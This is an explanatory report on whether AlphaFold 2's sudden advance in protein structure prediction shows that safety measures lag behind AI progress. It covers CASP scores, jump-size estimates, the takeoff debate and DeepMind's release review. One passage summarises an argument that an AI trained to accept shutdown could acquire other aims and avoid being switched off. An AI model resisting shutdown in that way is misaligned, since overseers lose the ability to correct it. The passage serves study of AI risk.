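# What AlphaFold shows about whether safety measures lag behind sudden advances in AI

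## What is AlphaFold supposed to show about sudden advances in AI?

AlphaFold 2 is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, showed it in November 2020 at the field's main assessment of prediction methods and released it openly in July 2021. (In this report, "AlphaFold" means AlphaFold 2, not the weaker 2018 system that DeepMind first gave that name.) It did far better than most biologists had expected. People who debate the risks of AI soon cited it as an example of a sudden jump, meaning an advance well ahead of what past progress on a stated measure had led people to expect.

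A safety measure is any step by a developer, a research field or a government meant to reduce the harm a capability could do. Such steps take time to prepare, so they may come too late if a capability arrives all at once. AlphaFold looks like a real case for checking this worry, because anyone could download it within eight months of its unveiling, and nobody has publicly traced any misuse to it. What one can conclude from this depends on exactly how one states the worry and on some facts about proteins.

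### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), John Moult, who chairs the assessment, explained that insulin needs its precise structure to regulate blood sugar, as antibodies need theirs to fight infection. Drug developers want to know these shapes because they show where on a protein a drug might act.

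Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory is slow. The older methods include X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from how it scatters X-rays. According to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of the system, each structure could take up to years of work on equipment worth millions of dollars. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that around 100,000 distinct proteins had measured structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Even for human proteins, decades of effort had produced structures for only 17% of the amino acids, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

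A protein's amino acid sequence is much easier to determine than its shape, so biologists had long hoped to compute the shape from the sequence. Christian Anfinsen's experiments in 1961 gave them reason to think this was possible by showing that the sequence encodes the folded structure. The difficulty is that a chain could take a vast number of shapes. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) repeats a classic estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids, trying shapes at random, would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years to find the right one. Most real proteins made of a single compact unit fold in milliseconds to seconds.

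AlphaFold avoids the search by learning from examples. Its main inputs are a protein's sequence and a set of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together across those relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind trained a neural network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The network learned to predict the atoms' coordinates from such clues in the sequences, and to estimate how reliable each part of its prediction is. One prediction takes about a minute on a graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids.

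Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, and that it is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. It also doesn't explain how a protein folds. Bouatta and colleagues compare solving the prediction task to gaining a powerful new laboratory technique for determining structures, which seems about right.

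### How the field measured it

Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 as a blind test, and it takes place every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, but have not published. They send teams only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to return predictions, which independent scientists then compare with the laboratory results. CASP14, the 2020 round, involved about 100 proteins and about 100 teams. Since nobody could look up the answers, it was hard to fake a good score or to get one by tuning a method to known cases.

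The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the share of a protein that a team placed correctly. The exact definition, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* sets out, uses one carbon atom from each amino acid in the chain. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångström of their proper places. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 across.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

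$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Suppose 40% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all within 8. The score is the average of these percentages, 70. An atom that is 3 ångströms out still counts for half, because it is within the two looser limits, so a middling score can mean that the overall shape is right but some details are wrong.

By Bouatta and colleagues' rule of thumb, a score of around 70 means the overall shape is right, around 90 means the atomic detail is right too, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment. Moult set a lower threshold, telling DeepMind that a score of about 90 was informally considered competitive with experimental results. AlphaFold's median score at CASP14 was 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest, which had no detectable relation to any known structure. This put it far ahead of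 every other entrant. About two thirds of its predictions scored above 90, so most met Moult's standard, though the typical prediction fell a little short of the stricter one. The result covered single proteins, not the complexes that proteins form together.

Teams made their predictions between May and July 2020, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November. DeepMind said at the time that it was still working out how to give others access. It published the method and the code on 15 July 2021. A week later, it and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a public research body, opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, as EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021) reported. These covered nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms. DeepMind therefore had a working system by mid-2020, about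 a year before outsiders could run it.

### The argument about timing

AlphaFold entered the debate on AI risk through a disagreement over how fast AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects an abrupt change, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks a gradual one is more likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this matters for safety. If progress is gradual, people can test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones and get governments on board before the situation becomes desperate. If it is abrupt, people will have little warning and will need to have protections in place beforehand, with no chance to learn by trial and error.

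One can state the resulting argument, the lag argument, in four premises:

1. Some capabilities arrive in sudden jumps.
2. Suitable safety measures take time that a jump does not allow.
3. The capability can be used, or can act, in the meantime.
4. The resulting harm is serious and hard to undo.

The argument needs all four claims, and AlphaFold came up in the debate as evidence for the one about jumps, alongside the atomic bomb, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky described the 2018 system as a forerunner that was not good enough to replace other ways of finding a protein's structure, whereas its successor was. He added that neither had much affected the real world. Designing a vaccine already took only a day, he said, and bureaucracy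 took up the rest of the time. So although Yudkowsky pressed the example, he did not offer it as a case of harm.

How much support a single jump lends to the general claim is also open to dispute. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by the years of past progress it would have taken to get the same improvement. On measures that people care about, the group found jumps of more than about ten years to be rare, and had verified around five. It also said what would raise its expectation of jumps on the way to human-level AI: at least one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Protein prediction is an attractive candidate, since the field had competed on published scores since 1994. It is also an awkward one for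 Christiano, who holds that when people deliberately optimise something it tends to improve smoothly. (Whether AlphaFold's advance really counts as a large jump is a separate matter, and the answer depends on the baseline.)

The premise about time implicitly compares sudden advances with gradual ones, but institutions may be slow in both cases. Yudkowsky himself pointed to Covid, which he called a fairly smooth process that arrived in predictable waves, and complained that American drug regulators kept to their leisurely pace anyway. If a safety measure would also have been missing after a gradual advance, the jump did not cause the lag. AlphaFold therefore supports the full argument only if some safety measure came late partly because the advance was fast.

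Open release bears on the other two premises. After July 2021, anyone with the skill and the computers could use AlphaFold, and DeepMind had no practical way to take the code back. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* discusses Evo 2, a more recent openly released biological AI tool (an AI system trained mainly on biological data for a narrow set of tasks), and says that controlling the use of such a tool becomes harder once it is widely distributed. But a release can be irreversible without causing irreversible harm. Whether the harm can be reversed depends on the hazard, which is the harm a capability could do if no safety measure existed.

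### Slow institutions and straying machines

There are two versions of the lag argument, and people often conflate them. The institutional version holds that reviewers, developers and governments will not have suitable safety measures ready when a capability becomes usable. This delay is the governance lag. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, warns that weak safeguards in biology can let scientific capability advance faster than the systems that should prevent misuse, though it also warns that heavy restrictions can slow useful research. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, makes a related complaint that governance of the most advanced AI relies too much on companies' voluntary restraint, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for requiring review before deployment. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*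 (June 2026) described a critical debate among scientists over how to reconcile open research with biosecurity, the effort to keep biology from being used to cause harm.

The technical version is about the AI system. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning roughly that its skills will carry over to new situations but its trained good behaviour will not. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The company teaches it to follow instructions and to let its operators switch it off, and the training seems to work. Then the AI becomes good at reasoning in areas far from anything in its training. Soares thinks its skills will still work there because an AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks. He sees nothing comparable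 that would bring its aims into line with those of its makers, and an AI with other aims has a reason to avoid being switched off. His main analogy is human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who invented condoms.

This claim is contested. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI is and how closely people supervise it.

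AlphaFold provides little evidence about whether an AI's abilities carry over to new settings better than its trained good behaviour does. Its abilities did carry over. Jumper and colleagues tested it on thousands of structures that were newer than anything in its training data, and it stayed accurate. But it has no trained good behaviour that could break down in a new setting. Training pushed its predicted atoms toward their measured positions, and when someone runs it, it takes in a sequence and puts out coordinates. It has no aims and takes no actions in the world. Any harm would have to come through people who used its predictions, so AlphaFold is at most a test of whether institutions' safety measures lag behind sudden advances in AI.

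### Three ways to read the case

People can interpret AlphaFold in three ways as a reference case, meaning a past case that they use to judge what will happen in a new one.

AlphaFold may support the argument that safety measures lag behind sudden advances in AI, because nobody outside DeepMind was responsible for requiring a dual-use review, an assessment before release of whether work done for good ends could also be used to cause serious harm. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind did seek advice from more than 30 outside experts. The example therefore supports only the narrower claim that this check happened because one company chose to make it, and that measures that did not depend on the developer's goodwill came later or not at all.

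AlphaFold may instead count against the argument that safety measures lag behind sudden advances. A powerful tool appeared suddenly and was released to everyone, and no one has publicly traced any harm to it. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse in September 2022. How strong this evidence is depends on whether someone who accepts the lag argument should have expected harm from this particular tool, and on whether misuse would have become known.

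It may also be impossible to test the argument with AlphaFold, because the hazard was low from the start. The experts whom DeepMind consulted judged that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, given the practical barriers. This is DeepMind's own summary of their advice, but it should be taken seriously, because someone who wanted to do harm with a predicted shape would still have to make something in a laboratory and get it to work. If the experts were right, slow and quick institutions would have led to much the same result, so we can't infer from the absence of harm which kind we have. How long reviewers and governments took to respond, and why, could still be informative, even if AlphaFold turned out to be fairly safe.

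## Was AlphaFold 2's advance really sudden?

The argument that safety measures lag behind AI advances begins with the claim that some capabilities arrive in sudden jumps. AlphaFold 2 surprised people, but defensible estimates of how early it came range from about half a year to almost two decades, depending on the schedule used for comparison. The best guide is probably a set of forecasts by a specialist in the field, who had expected results this good about seven to ten years later than they came.

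### Counting years of progress

The measure of a jump that AI Impacts uses works by division. One takes the gain that an advance brought and divides it by the average yearly gain beforehand:

$$\text{size of jump in years} = \frac{\text{gain from the advance}}{\text{earlier gain per year}}$$

In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. That figure depends on which earlier years are used to calculate the previous rate, and AI Impacts says it uses judgment to choose them. The choice matters a great deal in protein prediction because earlier progress was so uneven.

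At the first CASP, in 1994, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random, which corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 20. The next few rounds brought improvements, mainly on targets of middling difficulty. Then, according to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, overall progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. (Lupas and his colleagues were among the assessors at CASP14.)

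Progress resumed in 2018. CASP's organisers reported in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) that the best models in that round scored above 60 even on the hardest targets. A score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Their 2021 paper of the same title (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues) put the best models in the 2020 round at about 85 on the hardest targets. The table gives approximate scores for the best models from any team at the two ends of CASP's difficulty scale.

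| Round | Easiest targets | Hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | about 90 | about 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | about 90 | above 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | about 95 | about 85 |

These numbers are points on trend lines that the organisers drew through the best model for each target, so one shouldn't mix them up with AlphaFold's medians. Those were 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest, and they describe one team's typical prediction. (The 40 for 2016 is what Lupas and colleagues read off a CASP chart.)

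Scores hardly jumped on the easiest targets. These proteins have close relatives with known structures, which teams had long used as templates. The organisers had also thought that the highest possible score was about 90, given the errors in laboratory measurements. Nearly all of the surprise was about proteins without such relatives.

How sudden AlphaFold 2's advance looks depends on which earlier years set the trend. The best score on the hardest targets rose by about 25 points between 2018 and 2020. It had risen by about 20 points between 2016 and 2018, or 10 a year. At that rate, 25 points would have taken two and a half years, so the 2020 result came only half a year early. If we assume the score stayed near 40 from 2002 to 2016, the average rate from 2002 to 2018 was 1.25 points a year. At that rate, 25 points would have taken 20 years, so the result came 18 years early. If the trend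 is measured only up to 2016, the rate is close to zero and this calculation gives no sensible answer.

AI Impacts considers jumps of more than about ten years' progress rare, so AlphaFold 2's advance is unremarkable by the half-year figure and exceptional by the 18-year one. Neither baseline is very good. The half-year figure relies on a trend through only two rounds, and the gain between them was itself a surprise. The 18-year figure comes from averaging a long period of little progress with a short period of rapid progress.

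Points on this scale also aren't equally hard to gain. In the 2020 results, a GDT_TS of 80 corresponded to an error of about 2.5 ångströms and a score of 90 to about 1.5, so those ten points required cutting the error by 40%. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on single proteins improved slightly in 2022 and almost not at all in 2024, probably because most predictions already agree with experiments as well as the experiments' own errors allow. Accuracy therefore stood still for a long time, rose steeply twice and then leveled off, so no single yearly rate describes its history well.

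### What a specialist had expected

A forecast by someone who knew the field avoids some of this trouble, because the forecaster has already weighed the long standstill against the recent gains. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, had built one of the first neural networks to predict a protein's structure directly from its sequence. After the 2018 round, he published his expectations for the next four years. His *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), written after the 2020 round, compares those expectations with what happened. His "error" is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and measured positions of one carbon atom per amino acid.

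| What he expected | When he expected it | AlphaFold in 2020 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 | 2022 | 92.4 | at least 2 |
| GDT_TS above 90 for most targets | late 2020s | about two thirds of targets | about 7 to 9 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms | at least 2 |
| Median error of 1.6 ångströms | end of the 2020s | 1.6 ångströms | about 9 or 10 |

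AlphaFold passed the milestones he had set for 2022 at least two years early, and it arrived seven to ten years before he expected a system that good. The longer figure is more relevant to the argument that safety measures lag, because those measures have to suit what a system can do. If someone in 2018 had planned to have measures ready by 2028 for predictions of near-experimental accuracy, the open release in July 2021 would have come about seven years too soon.

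AlQuraishi made another comparison that implies an advance of similar size. In 2012 a neural network did so well on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, that the whole field of computer vision took notice. He thought AlphaFold's result was more like reaching the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012, a jump of eight years.

These numbers warrant caution. AlQuraishi is one person, and he never published the forecast for the late 2020s. He reported it from memory after seeing the result, and people can misremember how surprised they were. But he was correcting readers who had credited him with foreseeing the advance, so he was hardly trying to make himself look good.

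His forecasts also seem to have been about right for everybody except DeepMind. He judged the next-best team's 2020 results to be roughly on track for an error of 4 ångströms by 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by 2020 other groups had overtaken DeepMind's 2018 system, and that automatic servers, which work without human help, had about matched the best 2018 results from any team. Without DeepMind, 2020 would have looked like another round of good progress, but DeepMind usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, where the second-best models were below 60. The organisers judged the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so an easy set of proteins doesn't explain DeepMind's scores.

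A jump of seven to ten years is therefore the most plausible estimate, though a rough one. It applies only to predicting the structures of single proteins. Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved little in 2020 and greatly in 2022, when teams applied AlphaFold's methods to them. For RNA, deep learning had still not overtaken older methods in 2024.

### Why 2018 was only a partial warning

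DeepMind's 2018 system worked in two stages. A neural network used statistics on which positions in the related sequences change together to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids. A separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those distances as well as possible. A weakness of this approach is that the predicted distances can contradict one another. If the network puts amino acid A 5 ångströms from B, B 5 ångströms from C, and A 15 ångströms from C, no arrangement in space satisfies all three distances, so the fitting procedure can only approximate them.

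AlphaFold 2 uses one network to go from sequences to atomic coordinates. It takes the related sequences as input instead of a statistical summary of them, and it uses attention, a technique from language processing, to repeatedly identify which parts are most informative. DeepMind trained the whole network to make the final structure more accurate. The network in the 2018 system was trained only to predict the distances between amino acids.

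Lupas and colleagues considered this end-to-end training an important part of AlphaFold's success. AlQuraishi had already publicly proposed the idea after the 2018 round, and he and a team that included John Ingraham had each built an end-to-end system. These systems made little or no use of related sequences, though, and couldn't compete with methods that did.

Anyone tracking how accurately researchers could predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, could also see progress by 2016. Researchers had tried for a quarter of a century to predict contacts by looking for positions that change together. For many years only about 20% of the most confident predictions were right, because two positions that don't touch may still change together if both touch a third. Newer statistical methods considered all the pairs at once, which helped to separate direct contacts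 from indirect links, and the best precision rose to 47% in 2016. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that deep learning raised it to 70% in 2018, with several groups doing about equally well. *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, the assessment of that round's hard targets, likewise described the 2018 gains as building on progress between 2014 and 2016.

DeepMind's system won the 2018 round by more than the usual margin, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. Lupas and colleagues called its performance more incremental than transformational. AlQuraishi thought it was in line with expected academic progress, only faster. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had again done in two years what he had expected to take four, and guessed a median score of about 80.

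Specialists had also misjudged what atomic accuracy would require. CASP added a category for refining rough models in 2008 because the organisers believed that learning from known structures had limits, and that atomic accuracy would need methods that represent the physical interactions between atoms. AlQuraishi says he might even have called an error of 1.6 ångströms unachievable without such methods. After the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the organisers' assumption was probably wrong. So specialists could see that progress had sped up, but they expected an obstacle that did not appear.

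AlQuraishi thinks this sort of mistake is hard to avoid. In an engineering problem, competent people know which pieces they need and can estimate how long they will take to build. In a scientific problem, they don't know the route, and finding it may take a year, a decade or a century. He had thought he understood protein prediction well, and his estimate was still far off. If he's right, people can see from a precursor like the 2018 system that a capability is coming without knowing when it will arrive.

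### Expected, but not so soon

People outside the field had a similar experience. Yudkowsky has claimed that AlphaFold surprised the same sort of people who find Christiano's case for gradual progress persuasive. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, allow a rough check of this claim, because its AI forecasts have tended to agree with Christiano's view.

From early 2019, forecasters on Metaculus gave a probability of more than 80% to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031, so they clearly expected one, though probably not by 2020. Spreading an 80% chance evenly over the twelve years from 2019 to 2030 gives a chance of only about 13% for the first two years. No one on Metaculus made that 13% forecast, but it gives a rough sense of how surprising the breakthrough was. An event with a 13% chance is surprising but not shocking, and Yudkowsky's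 charge seems too strong if he means that these forecasters had no idea what was coming.

This evidence is thin. It comes from one question, which asked about a breakthrough before a deadline and not about how accurate the best system would be in a given year. AlphaFold did not even meet the question's strict criteria, although most people would call it a breakthrough. Forecasters could be too bullish as well. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), they gave 90% to a win at the 2022 CASP for a company owned by Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, and the answer was no. (Winning also depends on who enters, so this isn't much of a test of their technical judgment.)

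### Precursors, trends and crowded fields

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is partly about whether precursors like the 2018 system make an advance gradual. In the essay that Yudkowsky answers line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. One objection is that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, and evolution took little time to get from one level to the other. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that traits can change very quickly when nothing is optimising them. People who build AI will be optimising for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily.

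Yudkowsky agrees that after any sudden advance, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. But he denies that a small change in the technology implies a small change in what it can do. By his account, AlphaGo added very little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in Go-playing strength. Likewise, an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, but it would have been little use as a warning.

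The history of protein prediction fits his description fairly well. Contact prediction, attention and end-to-end training were all public before 2020, and none of them made scores on hard targets rise smoothly. It also includes an example of the kind of threshold he has in mind, where a somewhat worse system is of little use for a particular job. In August 2020, CASP's organisers and assessors met online to discuss the astonishing predictions of an entrant they knew only as group 427. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

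Lupas and his colleagues suggested a test on which nobody could cheat. They had X-ray data for a protein from the membrane of a microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure from the data. A sufficiently accurate prediction can supply the missing information. DeepMind (Group 427) sent a model that scored around 80, and the researchers used it to solve the structure easily. The next-best teams' models scored around 55. They had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be good starting points. Even if the field had improved smoothly from 55 to 80, this use would have become practical rather abruptly.

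A defender of Christiano's view could point out that AlphaFold 2 had a slightly worse predecessor, which DeepMind had shown two years earlier. In that round, the best scores on hard targets had already covered nearly half the distance from about 40 to the roughly 85 that AlphaFold 2 reached. Anyone who extrapolated the two-year trend would have expected something like AlphaFold 2's accuracy by 2020 or 2021. But this defence works only with hindsight, because a well-informed specialist who saw the same trend still expected such accuracy only near the end of the decade.

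Christiano also expects progress to be mostly gradual in a crowded, well-funded field, because people find the easy improvements quickly. He thinks a large jump is more likely where few people have been looking. Whether AlphaFold's field was crowded depends on how one defines it. Almost 100 groups entered CASP in each of 2018 and 2020, which seems crowded. But AlphaFold's training used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips for several weeks, which AlQuraishi considered a lot by academic standards. He had also criticised drug companies for not investing in the problem. DeepMind was not the only large company involved, since the Chinese technology company Tencent had a prediction server in the 2020 round, but there were probably few others.

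Whether AlphaFold looks like an exception to Christiano's rule depends on how the field is defined. It does if the field is protein structure prediction, but a jump is less surprising if the field is protein prediction by large AI companies, because few of them were working on it. Both definitions are reasonable, which makes the rule hard to use for predictions. Someone who chooses the definition after seeing the result can say that almost any jump happened in an uncrowded field.

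Even so, one exception would not refute Christiano, who says that abrupt gains are a minority of progress, not that they never happen. He has put about 30% on a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four. AlphaFold is stronger evidence against the view that a jump is nearly impossible on a measure that many people have spent years trying to improve. If one accepts AlQuraishi's forecasts as the baseline, it is a clear case of such a jump, but one case can't show how often such jumps happen. A jump in a technical score also need not change much in the wider world, as Yudkowsky himself stressed when he said that AlphaFold had changed little outside the laboratory.

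### Who knew in advance

All of these estimates measure how surprised people outside DeepMind were. The company's researchers could test each new version against known structures whenever they liked, so they presumably watched the accuracy rise over many months. Christiano has made the same point about large private projects. A team may put in 20 person-years before it announces anything, and it sees its results improve during that time, while outsiders see only a sudden leap at the end.

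People outside DeepMind learned of the advance in stages. DeepMind was submitting its predictions to CASP by the summer of 2020. By August the assessors knew that some entrant had done something extraordinary, but not which one, because CASP hides the teams' identities from them. AlQuraishi heard the median score shortly before the conference, and the public heard at the end of November.

Even then, outsiders learned little about how the system worked. In 2018, DeepMind had given two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. AlQuraishi complained that its 2020 presentation barely resembled a methods talk, and worried that the company would lose goodwill by withholding details.

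DeepMind had about a year between making its CASP predictions and releasing the system, with its full method, in July 2021. Everyone else had about seven and a half months from the announcement, and for much of that time they didn't know how AlphaFold worked or what kind of access DeepMind would offer. A government or scientific body could have started work on safety measures in December 2020, but without being able to examine or run the system. Before the announcement, only DeepMind knew both what the system could do and that it might release it, so any preparation then had to come from the company. DeepMind did take outside advice on the release.

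## Did anyone assess the risks before AlphaFold was released?

DeepMind says it considered the risks before releasing AlphaFold, contrary to a common claim that there was no dual-use review. By its account, it asked more than 30 outsiders for advice and put its release plan to an internal committee. But no outside body had to approve the release, and DeepMind doesn't appear to have published the assessment. Almost everything we know about the process comes from DeepMind.

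### What DeepMind says it did

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the fullest description on DeepMind's website in September 2022, fourteen months after the release. They write that, while preparing for CASP14, DeepMind realised how capable AlphaFold might be. It then began to ask how the system could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have and how to share it responsibly. This was probably in the first half of 2020, since teams started submitting predictions that May. Griffin, Howard and colleagues also date DeepMind's first work on biosecurity to 2020 in a later company document, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. They say that discussions of AI and biosecurity were rare at that time and often involved only a handful of people.

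DeepMind lacked expertise in many of these areas, so it consulted people from biology research, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't name them or say how many came from each field. This makes the figure of 30 hard to interpret, because structural biologists and biosecurity specialists are qualified to judge different things. TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution* described the group as experts in bioethics and security, which makes it sound more focused on security than DeepMind's own description does.

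The company says it was cautious about misuse at first. It considered accidents and deliberate harm, and how AlphaFold might interact with existing and future technologies. The experts thought practical barriers kept the risk low, which reassured the company, but it also concluded that future advances would need careful evaluation. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access.

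Much of the advice had little to do with misuse. Experimental biologists wanted AlphaFold to report how reliable each part of a prediction was, so they would know when to use another method. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to keep them and advised it on how to present the uncertainty. Cusack, Eustermann and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Great expectations* that low confidence may help to identify a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape on its own. The experts also encouraged DeepMind to give practical help to scientists working on neglected tropical diseases, and it formed partnerships with some of them.

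DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee then endorsed a set of releases. This committee meets every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its members rotate, and they include ethicists, security experts and policy staff as well as machine learning researchers and engineers. The releases it endorsed were:

- two papers in the journal *Nature*, with open source code
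- an online notebook in which anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure
- the free database run with EMBL-EBI, with prominent labels for high and low confidence
- the partnerships on neglected diseases and other underfunded work.

The database entry in this list includes the July 2022 expansion from nearly 1 million structures to more than 200 million. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't say whether the committee considered the expansion separately or treated the original consultation as covering it.

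The consultation seems to have made the release larger. Experts argued for open access and for keeping predictions that DeepMind might have left out, and the only reported restriction may not have been a safety measure. In July 2022, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that the company had made some adjustments after the risk assessment to be "careful" with viral proteins, but a spokesperson later told TIME that DeepMind had excluded them for technical reasons. If the spokesperson was right, the consultation led to no known change that reduced what a malicious user could get. Leaving viral proteins out of the database would have been a weak precaution anyway, because anyone with the code could run it on a viral sequence.

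### Four things "review" can mean

People may disagree about whether AlphaFold had a review because they mean different things by "review". The word can refer to at least four things, and DeepMind did only some of them.

| Kind of review | Before the July 2021 release |
|---|---|
| Internal assessment by the developer | Yes, by DeepMind's account |
| Advice from outsiders | Yes, from more than 30 people, whom DeepMind chose and has not named |
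| A published assessment that others can check | No; DeepMind gave brief summaries a year or more later |
| Approval by a body able to refuse | No outside body; unclear for the internal committee |

DeepMind said little about the review at the time. When the database opened on 22 July 2021, Hassabis wrote in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands* about the expected benefits, the early users and the work of building the system, but mentioned neither a risk assessment nor outside experts. A year later, Hassabis (2022) described the consultation in one sentence of *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe*. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published their account that September. In March 2024 a DeepMind spokesperson told GeekWire (2024) that there had been "a comprehensive consultation" before the release, adding only that it had involved a number of external experts.

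None of these statements contains the assessment. They don't explain what kinds of misuse the experts considered, which practical barriers they relied on or whether any of them disagreed. Outsiders therefore have DeepMind's conclusion and a one-phrase reason for it. (For AlphaFold 3, in 2024, the company published a fuller explanation at launch.)

It is also uncertain whether the committee could have blocked AlphaFold if the research team and the company's leaders had wanted to go ahead. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't say whether it had that authority. They say that the reviewers regularly suggest changing or slowing down research, and point out projects that need more outside advice. The role they describe is milder than that of the institutional review boards at American universities, which have a similar name but can stop research on human subjects.

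Some evidence suggests that DeepMind's internal process can lead to restrictions. For AlphaMissense, a later model that predicts which small changes to a protein are likely to cause disease, the company held back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. According to an opinion piece in Undark, DeepMind's responsible AI team and an anonymous outside biosafety expert assessed that decision. This makes it less likely that DeepMind's reviews were only a formality, though it doesn't show what the committee could do in 2021.

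American rules on dual-use research did not require a risk assessment for software like AlphaFold, because at the time they centred on experiments with listed pathogens and toxins.

### How far to trust the account

DeepMind had reasons to want AlphaFold released. In July 2021, Hassabis told The Verge, in *DeepMind creates 'transformative' map of human proteins drawn by artificial intelligence*, that the company had always planned to make the predictions freely available. He also said its focus on research brought benefits such as prestige and goodwill among scientists. If free release was always the plan, the review was probably more about how to release AlphaFold than whether to.

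By Hassabis's account, DeepMind pledged at the CASP14 conference to share its methods and provide broad access. The company hasn't said how many of the 30 experts it had consulted by then. If it consulted most of them afterwards, they were advising on a public promise that it could not easily have taken back.

It is harder to tell whether DeepMind's financial interest favoured openness or secrecy. Its parent company later created Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to discover drugs, and a company planning to enter that business might have preferred to keep its best tool to itself. But DeepMind clearly stood to gain in reputation from openness.

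There are still two good reasons to take the low-risk judgement seriously. First, DeepMind had to make it before anyone knew how the release would turn out. The company couldn't change that decision afterwards, although it explained its reasons later and could have made them sound better once no misuse had appeared. It would also have taken much of the blame if someone had used the system to cause harm.

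The other reason is that people can check the claim about practical barriers against what AlphaFold could do. On the day the database opened, Cusack and colleagues, most or all of them EMBL scientists, listed the method's limits. It did not predict how a protein fits together with other proteins, DNA or small molecules. DeepMind had not trained or validated it for predicting the effects of mutations. A predicted structure might suggest what a protein does, but researchers would have to test that experimentally. Someone who wanted to make a toxin more dangerous would need to know what a change to the protein does, and AlphaFold was poorly suited to predicting that.

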